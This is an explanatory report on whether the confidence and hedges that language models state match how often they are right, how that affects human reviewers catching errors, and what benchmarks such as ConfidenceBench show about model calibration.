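# Stated confidence and hedging in language model outputs: calibration and effects on human review

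## Stated confidence, calibration and review: the basic terms

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions, summarise documents and write code by producing text one small piece (a token) at a time. Some of this text is wrong, and the errors often read as smoothly as the rest. A model can state how sure it is, with a number ("80% confident") or a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), and many researchers and developers hope these statements will help people catch mistakes. This report covers whether stated confidence tracks correctness, and whether it changes what people accept, reject and verify, and which errors they catch, when they check AI output.

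Suppose a teacher is checking a model's answers to a physics quiz and must accept or reject each one. A 1.5 kg cart runs into a 0.5 kg cart at rest and sticks to it. Which quantity do the two carts then share: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? One answer gives velocity without hedging, and another gives velocity but begins "I am not sure". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, obtained both versions from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Velocity is right, so the teacher would wrongly reject the second answer if she relied on its hedge. The hedge came from the researchers' instruction to mention being unsure, not from the physics, and a different instruction produced "I am sure" with the same answer. One of the "I am sure" versions gives a false reason, that collisions conserve velocity (they conserve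 momentum).

### Numbers, hedges and internal confidence

Verbalised confidence is a model's statement of how likely it is to be right. It may be a number or words, and researchers ask for it in several formats. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked the same models for an integer from 0 to 100, for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer scored +1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a pass is a rough statement of confidence without a number.

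A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, contrast hedges with strengtheners like "I am sure that", and point out that people also hedge to be polite. A hedge in a model's output may likewise be a habit of phrasing that doesn't reflect any estimate of probability.

Internal confidence is a probability that an observer estimates from the model's token probabilities, or from agreement among repeated samples, rather than from the model's statements about itself. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the model's next-token probabilities for the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to one. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers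 that take the model's hidden activations as input.

A person reading the answer normally doesn't see the model's internal confidence. In an invented example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model's internal confidence in its answer is 0.46, while a person who sees only the explanation puts the chance that the answer is correct at 0.95. Developers can't always get the internal figures either. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies that sell access to their models often withhold the token probabilities, whereas anyone can ask a model for a percentage. Readers also can't tell whether a developer estimated confidence separately and had the model word its answer to match, or let the model produce the estimate and wording together.

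### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a calibrated model states 45% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 45 of them should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates right outputs from wrong ones. A signal can have either property without the other.

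In a hypothetical example, two models give the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong. The "graded" model varies its stated confidence, while the "constant" model states 80% for every answer.

| Answer | Outcome | Graded model states | Squared error | Constant model states | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 90% | 0.01 each | 80% | 0.04 each |
| 6 and 7 | right | 70% | 0.09 each | 80% | 0.04 each |
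| 8 | wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 9 | right | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The graded model has five answers at 90% (all right), three at 70% (two right) and two at 40% (one right):

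$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|1.00-0.90| + \tfrac{3}{10}\,|0.67-0.70| + \tfrac{2}{10}\,|0.50-0.40| = 0.08$$

The constant model has one bin, with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, so its ECE is 0, which is perfect calibration. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn, the choice of bins also affects ECE. Putting all ten of the graded model's answers into a single bin lowers its ECE to 0.06 without changing any of its statements.

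The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.24 for the graded model and 1.60 for the constant one, which gives scores of 0.124 and 0.160. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that honesty minimises it. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is

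$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and only $p = q$ brings the first term on the right to zero.

The constant model therefore has a better ECE but a worse Brier score than the graded model. Ghosh and colleagues explain why with a decomposition from weather forecasting. When all the answers in a bin share one stated value, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap, resolution is how much the accuracy of the separate bins varies around overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. The sum is 0.007 − 0.043 + 0.160 for the graded model and 0 − 0 + 0.160 for the constant model. The graded model's reliability term adds a little to its score, but its resolution term subtracts about six times as much.

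AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. The graded model gave the right answer more confidence in 12 of them, equal confidence in three and less in one. With half credit for a tie, the convention in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), its AUROC is 13.5/16, or 0.84. All 16 of the constant model's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The treatment of ties matters because stated percentages tend to be round numbers, which often tie. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts only strict wins, and applied literally it would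 give the constant model 0.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that gave every answer the same confidence, 0.5, which was the average chance of being right, scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

What would the teacher get from the constant model? She would learn that about two answers in ten are wrong, which is worth knowing when she decides whether to use the model at all. She would learn nothing about which two. If she has time to check only two of the ten answers, and her checks never fail, she will find 0.4 errors on average, exactly as if she had picked at random with no confidence statement in front of her. With the graded model she would check the two answers at 40% and find one of the two errors; checking the three at 70% as well would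 turn up the other. (Whether a check is worth its cost is a further matter, for decision theory.)

A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. Halving every number the graded model states, to 45%, 35% and 20%, leaves its AUROC at 0.84 because the order of the answers does not change, but raises its ECE to 0.43. The teacher could still use the numbers to decide which answers to check first, but if she took them at face value, she would expect more than six errors where there are two.

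To compute ECE or a Brier score for a hedge such as "probably", researchers must first turn the word into a number. Ulmer and colleagues report that they do this by their own judgement or from surveys of what people take such words to mean. AUROC needs only a ranking, with hedged answers below unhedged ones. If the graded model dropped its numbers and hedged only the two answers at 40%, its AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.69. If it hedged everything at 70% or below, its AUROC would be 0.81, but it would hedge half of its answers. How much a reviewer can learn from a hedge therefore depends on where the model starts hedging, as well as on how well its underlying confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

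### Accepting and rejecting

A reviewer is a person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject an AI output. There are four possible cases, since the output can be right or wrong and the reviewer can either accept it or not.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Output is wrong | false acceptance | correct rejection |

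The review outcome consists of how many outputs fall in each of these cells, how many errors the reviewer corrects, and how much time she spends. A reviewer can reject a wrong output without correcting it. If the model had answered "mass" to the question about the carts, the teacher could have rejected that answer and also corrected it by writing "kinetic energy" in its place.

Overreliance is following an AI system when it is wrong, which the table records as false acceptances. Underreliance is refusing to follow the system when it is right, which the table records as false rejections. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found these broad definitions in about half of them. Most of the others used a narrower scheme, which requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for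 instance, counts overreliance only when someone starts with a correct decision and abandons it for wrong advice. A person who started with a wrong answer, received wrong advice and stayed wrong is overreliant under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. The narrow scheme better isolates the AI's effect on the decision, but it suits review work poorly because a person who checks AI output usually sees the output first and has no earlier answer to compare.

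Accepting an incorrect answer and rejecting a correct one rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who ask a chatbot questions. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose. Rejecting correct answers can do as much harm, though, when the reviewer's own judgement is poor or nobody else is available to ask.

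Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Omission errors matter for hedging because a reviewer who comes to treat hedges as warnings may take an unhedged answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, also uses the term. It requires providers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers remain aware of the tendency.

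A false acceptance alone does not establish automation bias, which is only one possible cause of the mistake. The reviewer may instead have checked carefully but lacked the knowledge to see the error.

### Trust, agreement and errors caught

Experiments on AI advice use several measures that are easy to confuse. A trust rating measures a person's attitude through a questionnaire. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two measures related to agreement, the switch fraction (how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's) and the weight of advice (how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's). Experimenters can calculate all of these without knowing whether the AI was right, but they need to know that to count the errors people catch.

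The measures can diverge widely on the ten answers. One reviewer accepts all ten, so her agreement rate is 100% and she catches neither error. Another rejects only the two wrong answers, which gives 80% agreement and both errors caught. A third rejects two of the right answers, so he also has 80% agreement, but he catches neither error and loses two good answers. All three could give the same trust rating afterwards. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad.

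Even a count of errors caught can mislead if it leaves out the right answers rejected. Suppose a developer puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of all ten answers, and a reviewer then rejects five of them at random. Her trust in the model and her agreement with it both fall. On average, she catches one of the two errors, where before she caught none, and rejects four of the eight right answers. She has become less willing to accept answers in general, but her ability to tell right ones from wrong ones, which psychologists measure separately as d′, is still zero.

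## Theory: when a hedge could improve a reviewer's decisions

Suppose the teacher has a stack of the model's quiz answers and one evening to get through them. She can accept an answer as it stands or check it first against the textbook. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $r$ the chance that her check reveals an error if there is one, $L$ the cost of a missed error (over and above the cost of putting it right) and $k$ the cost of the check. If she accepts the answer unchecked, she loses $pL$ on average. If she checks, she pays $k$ and still misses an error with probability $p(1-r)$, so her expected loss is $k + p(1-r)L$. Checking is therefore the better choice when

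$$p \times r \times L > k.$$

A bare "I'm not sure" bears only on $p$, while a hedge that names the doubtful step could also raise $r$ by showing her where to look. The bare hedge helps if it raises her estimate of $p$ for answers that are wrong more often than the rest and lowers it for the others, by enough to change what she does. Suppose a check takes one minute and never fails, writing her own answer takes four minutes, and a wrong answer that reaches the class does as much harm as 20 lost minutes. Then $L$ is 16 minutes, and she should check any answer whose chance of being wrong is above 1/16, or about 6%. If 40% of the hedged answers and 10% of the unhedged ones are wrong, she should check them all, as she would have done without the hedges.

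She can also throw an answer away unread and write her own, which always takes four minutes. Checking takes one minute, plus the four minutes of writing if the answer is wrong, so it is faster on average only while $p$ is below 75%. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for software agents that must decide whether to trust a stored memory. It shows that a check is worth doing only in a middle band, where its result could change the action. A very strong hedge could therefore save the teacher time by leading her to skip the check.

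Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker choose how hard to check. With $e$ for effort, they write the net gain from checking as

$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(e) - C_v(e).$$

Here $1-p_a$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, and $\phi(e)$ is the chance that effort $e$ detects the error. The square bracket is the value of detecting an error. It equals the worker's own chance of getting the task right ($p_w$) times the sum of what she gains from success ($b$) and what she avoids losing through failure ($\ell$), minus the cost of redoing the task ($C_w$). The last term is the cost of the effort. This is the same as the teacher's rule, except that detection now has diminishing returns, because the worker finds the obvious mistakes in the first minutes of a check.

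*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested that assumption on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked AI-written financial briefs by looking up lines in company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points, and each later one added eight or nine on average. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and, according to the paper, provides no direct evidence about people.

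The formula uses the worker's own stakes, which may differ from her employer's. In the illustrative figures that Huang and colleagues use, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker who weighs her own stakes correctly can therefore check less than her employer would like. An accurate hedge would not close this gap, because it improves her estimate of $p$ but does not change $L$.

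### One hundred outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong. Without hedges, a reviewer checks all the outputs equally lightly and finds half of the errors, or 10. If the model hedges 30 of the outputs, the reviewer concentrates on those and finds 90% of the errors among them, but only 10% of the errors in the rest. These rates are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

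| Errors among the 30 hedged outputs | Caught among hedged | Caught among unhedged | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 (hedges placed at random) | 5.4 | 1.4 | 6.8 |

The reviewer catches more errors than she did without hedges when 12 of the hedged outputs are wrong, but fewer when only 8 are. The hedges are still informative in the second case, since 27% of the hedged outputs are wrong, compared with 17% of the others. She catches fewer errors because she reacts as if the difference were much larger.

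One of the detection curves that Huang and colleagues suggest, $\phi(e) = 1 - \exp(-\alpha e)$, where $e$ is effort and $\alpha$ is skill at checking, gives a rough idea of how strongly she should react to a hedge. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the even check takes 69 units of effort over the 100 outputs and the lopsided one takes 76, so in the eight-error case the lopsided check takes slightly more work and catches fewer errors. The best split of the original 69 units in that case would aim to find 63% of the errors in the hedged outputs and 43% in the rest, and would catch 10.2 in all. In the 12-error case, the best split is 79% and 27%, which catches 11.7. A weak hedge can help her catch only slightly more errors at most, and overreacting to it can make her miss several times as many as she would have gained.

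Suppose that the model hedges 95 of the 100 outputs, and that all 20 errors are among them. None of the five unhedged outputs is wrong, but the chance of error in a hedged output is 21%, barely above the 20% that the reviewer would have assumed without the hedges. If she spreads her 69 units over the 95 hedged outputs, she finds 52% of the errors, or 10.4. She could keep up the 90% detection rate on all 95 and catch 18, but that takes 219 units, more than three times the effort. The extra catches would then come from the additional work, and an instruction to check everything thoroughly could have had the same effect.

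She may also stop paying attention to the hedges. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), a human-factors article about alerting systems, describes the "cry-wolf" phenomenon, in which people respond less to an alarm as its false alarms become more frequent. Here, 75 of the 95 hedges are on correct outputs. If she learns to ignore the hedges, she returns to the even check, with its 10 errors.

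### Sensitivity and the response criterion

These examples count the errors a reviewer catches but not the right outputs she rejects. Signal detection theory accounts for both. It assumes that reading an output gives her evidence of some strength that the output is right, and that she accepts the output if this strength exceeds her threshold. Right outputs tend to produce stronger evidence than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The response criterion, $c$, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those means.

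Let $H$ be the share of right outputs that she accepts and $F$ the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. For bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.31)$ is about −0.5. She leans towards accepting when $c$ is negative and towards rejecting when it is positive.

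Suppose the reviewer accepted 84% of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones when the model didn't hedge. The table compares two ways hedging might change her decisions on the same 80 right and 20 wrong outputs.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hedging | 67 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 77% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| She becomes stricter | 55 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 61% | 1.0 | 0 |
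| She tells right from wrong better | 67 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 73% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

The stricter reviewer catches four more errors but also rejects 12 more right outputs. Her agreement with the model falls by 16 points, although she is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The reviewer who has improved at this catches the same four extra errors without rejecting any more right outputs, so her agreement falls by only four points. An experimenter who recorded only agreement, and took a larger fall as a sign of more careful review, would wrongly rank the stricter reviewer higher.

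A stricter criterion can still improve a reviewer's decisions. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best criterion depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the observer is, and how harmful or beneficial each outcome is. Moving this reviewer's $c$ from −0.5 to 0 makes her decisions worse if a false acceptance and a false rejection do equal harm, but 0 is the best criterion if a false acceptance does four times the harm. A developer could probably move her criterion there by putting a fixed warning on every output, without knowing which outputs are wrong.

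When hedges do carry such information, the reviewer should use one threshold for hedged outputs and another for unhedged ones. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives this for a person working with a system that either flags a case or does not, and each threshold should lean towards the system's verdict. In the 12-error case, if a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, the reviewer should set $c$ at about 1.0 for hedged outputs and −0.7 for unhedged ones. She then accepts 60 of the 80 right outputs and five of the 20 wrong ones, which is more right outputs and fewer wrong ones than she would accept with a single threshold at 0. Her d′ over all 100 outputs rises from 1.0 to 1.3.

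That rise occurs even though she reads each output no better than before. Her d′ is still 1.0 within both the hedged and the unhedged outputs. The whole gain comes from combining her own judgement with the model's hedge, and it would shrink if the model hedged mainly where the output already looked doubtful to her. A study that only compares hedged outputs with unhedged ones will therefore find a shift in $c$ and no change in d′, even when hedging has helped. To detect the benefit, researchers need a group of reviewers who see the same outputs without hedges.

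### Responding to a hedge and to its absence

With the best pair of thresholds, the reviewer does better overall but accepts more of the wrong outputs that carry no hedge. She accepts 56% of them with $c$ at −0.7, compared with 31% under a single threshold.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have separate names for the two halves of her behaviour. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer calls them compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is leaving out precautions when no warning comes. ("Reliance" has a narrower meaning here than in "overreliance".) An earlier article, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested the distinction after an experiment in which participants made less than optimal use of warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid.

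For a reviewer, compliance means scrutinising or rejecting a hedged output, and reliance means accepting an unhedged one with little or no checking. A reviewer should base compliance on the share of hedged outputs that are wrong, which is 40% in the 12-error case. Even in that case, a reviewer who rejected every hedged output would lose 18 right ones. A reviewer should base reliance on the share of unhedged outputs that are right, which is 89% in the 12-error case and 83% in the eight-error case.

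In the 100-output example, compliance and reliance have opposite effects on the number of errors caught. In the eight-error case, compared with an even check, compliance raises the number caught among the hedged outputs from 4 to 7.2, while reliance lowers the number caught among the unhedged outputs from 6 to 1.2, so the reviewer catches 1.6 fewer errors overall. If she complied without relying, and gave the unhedged outputs the same light check as before, she would catch 13.2 errors, but with about 70% more effort. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time can't do that, because any extra attention to the hedged outputs has to come from the unhedged ones.

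A reader can take the absence of a hedge as a sign that an output is reliable only if she knows that the model sometimes hedges. If it never does, its wording gives her no reason to trust one output over another. A developer who adds hedges to some outputs therefore also changes what readers may infer from the rest.

One remedy is to keep reviewing cases that carry no warning. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. It compares reviewing only the cases an AI system has flagged for a possible error with an arrangement in which unflagged cases can also go to ordinary review. The second arrangement depends less on the AI's flags to find errors. But because flagged cases don't get a second review, it does worse when reviewers fail to correct a flagged error than when the AI misses one. The simulation assumes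 its detection and correction rates, and it doesn't let reviewers grow careless about unflagged cases, as real ones might.

### Two theories of attention and their predictions

Supervisory-monitoring theory concerns people who monitor several machines or displays and cannot look at all of them at once. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) summarise its main idea in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, attributing it to Moray and Inagaki among others: the more valuable people expect information to be for the task, the more they attend to it and the more deeply they process it. Even an ideal monitor will therefore rarely look at a machine that rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure. For this reason, Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacent". They argue, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to use it "is to blame the operator for failure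 to detect signals".

The same point follows from the teacher's rule. If only 2% of the unhedged answers are wrong, checking one saves her 0.02 × 16 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds, and takes a full minute. She should therefore leave these answers unchecked, even though one in 50 will be wrong. Similarly, at an error rate of 2%, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked nothing in three runs out of four. To show that the teacher is complacent, one would have to show that she checks less than is justified by the error rate, the time a check takes and the time she saves by catching an error.

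Researchers can compare how people monitor automation with how they would monitor it if they divided their attention sensibly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the most efficient way for people to divide their attention in a flight simulation in which one of the tasks is automated. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed less efficient monitoring among participants whose automation had been constantly and highly reliable. So at least some poor monitoring is worse than a sensible division of attention would produce.

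Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain such failures as lapses of attention. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both arise when people withdraw attention from the information they need to check the machine, especially when other tasks compete for it. A person can look straight at the contrary evidence and still fail to take it in. They also concluded from the experiments they reviewed that both experts and novices are prone to these failures, and that instructions do not reliably prevent them.

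The theories predict different effects of a hedge. If people divide their attention roughly as supervisory-monitoring theory describes, "I'm not sure" raises the value of checking, and the reviewer examines that output more closely. She should take longer over it, reject it more often if it is wrong and still accept it if it is right. Her d′ should then be higher for hedged outputs than for the same outputs without the hedge. Tatasciore and colleagues derive a further test from this idea. If people turn to the evidence when the machine reports low confidence, a fuller explanation of its reasoning should help most in those cases, because that is when people will read it.

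The attentional account is less definite about hedges. A hedge might draw a reviewer's attention back to an output she was about to accept without checking. It might equally lead a busy reviewer to rely on the hedge instead of checking, so that she rejects hedged outputs, whether right or wrong, and accepts the others. In that case $c$ would become stricter for hedged outputs and looser for unhedged ones, with no gain in d′ within either group. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe this possibility, and in their experiment with a decision aid that reported its confidence, $c$ changed but d′ did not.

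| Response to hedging | Hedged outputs | Unhedged outputs | Errors caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checking where the model hedges | more wrong ones rejected, right ones still accepted, more time spent | same check as before | more, at a cost in time |
| Attention moved from unhedged to hedged outputs | more wrong ones rejected, more time spent | more wrong ones accepted, less time spent | more or fewer, depending on where the errors are |
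| A shift in criterion without more checking | more rejected, right and wrong | more accepted, right and wrong | more or fewer, depending on where the errors are |
| Hedges ignored | no change | no change | no change |

Decision time alone cannot distinguish these responses, since a reviewer may hesitate over a hedged output without checking anything. To distinguish them, an experiment must include right and wrong outputs, each with and without hedges, and record what reviewers did with each kind.

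## Benchmarks: does the confidence a model states match how often it is right?

In the 100-output example, the reviewer caught more errors with hedges than without them when 12 of the 20 errors were in hedged outputs, and fewer when only 8 were. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well they can identify a real model's errors from its confidence. In most confidence benchmarks, the model gives a percentage rather than a hedge, because researchers can score a percentage without first deciding what a word means.

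### From question to score

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, illustrates the usual procedure. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the first author wrote by hand and keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. In one question, someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table, and the model must say where the marble is. The model chooses one of four options and gives the probability that its answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. The model returns the letter and number in a fixed, machine-readable format. If it returns B and 75, its squared error is 0.06 if B is right and 0.56 if B is wrong. The model's Brier score is the average squared error over all the questions.

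Some replies contain no usable answer letter. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat these as random guesses with 25% confidence, since leaving them out would favour models that refuse hard questions. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Many refusals across the benchmark occurred because models declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books, not because they were unsure of the answer.

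Researchers can ask a model for its numerical confidence together with its answer or in a second message. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz set. They also had each model answer every question three more times and measured internal confidence as the share of these answers that matched the first.

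| Model | Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | number given with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | number given afterwards | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | agreement of three further answers | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | number given with the answer | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | number given afterwards | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | agreement of three further answers | 0.144 | 0.790 |

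DeepSeek Flash was close to calibrated when it stated its confidence along with the answer. When the researchers asked afterwards, its stated confidence averaged 78%, but 91% of its answers were right. The same model can therefore look well calibrated or clearly underconfident, depending on when it is asked. The two models made only nine and eight errors on the 99 questions that counted, too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.92 from one of 0.96.

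In both models, agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did. All three further answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably improve the separation.

Stated confidence also depends on how it is requested. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again, once with a paraphrased question and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence changed by four to eight percentage points on average, and between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed 80%. A team that sent every answer below 80% to a reviewer would therefore send a somewhat different set if it changed the phrasing.

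The answer key can also distort the result. Automatic matching marked 14 of DeepSeek's 100 original answers as wrong. The researchers checked these by hand, found that four were right, and dropped one question because its answer is disputed. Some answers marked wrong in the study differed from the key only in form, such as "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In one case the key was wrong, because it listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. When a right answer given with 95% confidence is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence. This matters most for strong models, which make so few real errors that a few false ones can dominate the measurement.

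### Early results and ConfidenceBench

Early studies had mixed results. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence, using its actual accuracy as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. A study by Xiong and colleagues, which first appeared the same year, found that models usually overstated their confidence. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, it also found that calibration tended to improve with capability.

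ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from early 2026, on 200 questions, and ran the full set three times with each model. A human volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows results for the volunteer and seven of the models. The last column, which is not from the benchmark, gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the constant model in the ten-answer example.

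| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
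| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this. The comparison is harsher than it sounds, because a random guesser is wrong three times in four and says so. A model that is right 55% of the time and states 55% for every answer is perfectly calibrated and much more accurate, but scores 0.247.

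The constant-confidence column gives a fairer test. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser, but better than it would have if it had stated the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing overall from varying its confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored slightly better with a constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite much better.

ConfidenceBench reports no AUROC, but the gap between the last two columns gives some idea of discrimination. This gap equals resolution minus reliability, the two terms of the Brier score that depend on stated confidence. It is 0.103 for the volunteer, 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

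The volunteer was less accurate than either model and had a slightly worse Brier score, but the volunteer's confidence ratings were the most useful for identifying wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, but a reviewer would learn less from its confidence ratings.

Models failed in different ways on the four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly every answer, and was badly overconfident about physical scenes and the exact wording of books. On "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, strong models stated 25% but were right far more often than that. Their caution was reasonable, and the wrong options may have been less plausible than the author intended.

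GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. At the high setting it was 0.121, which differs from the standard score by less than the variation between runs. Damani and colleagues cite conflicting studies, one in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident and two in which reflection improved their calibration.

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, are also asked to state their confidence. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, uses those confidence levels to compute a root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, and neither accuracy nor calibration error measures discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its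 wrong ones.

### Numbers bunched at the top

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a stated confidence below 50%. Most of the stated confidences were one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

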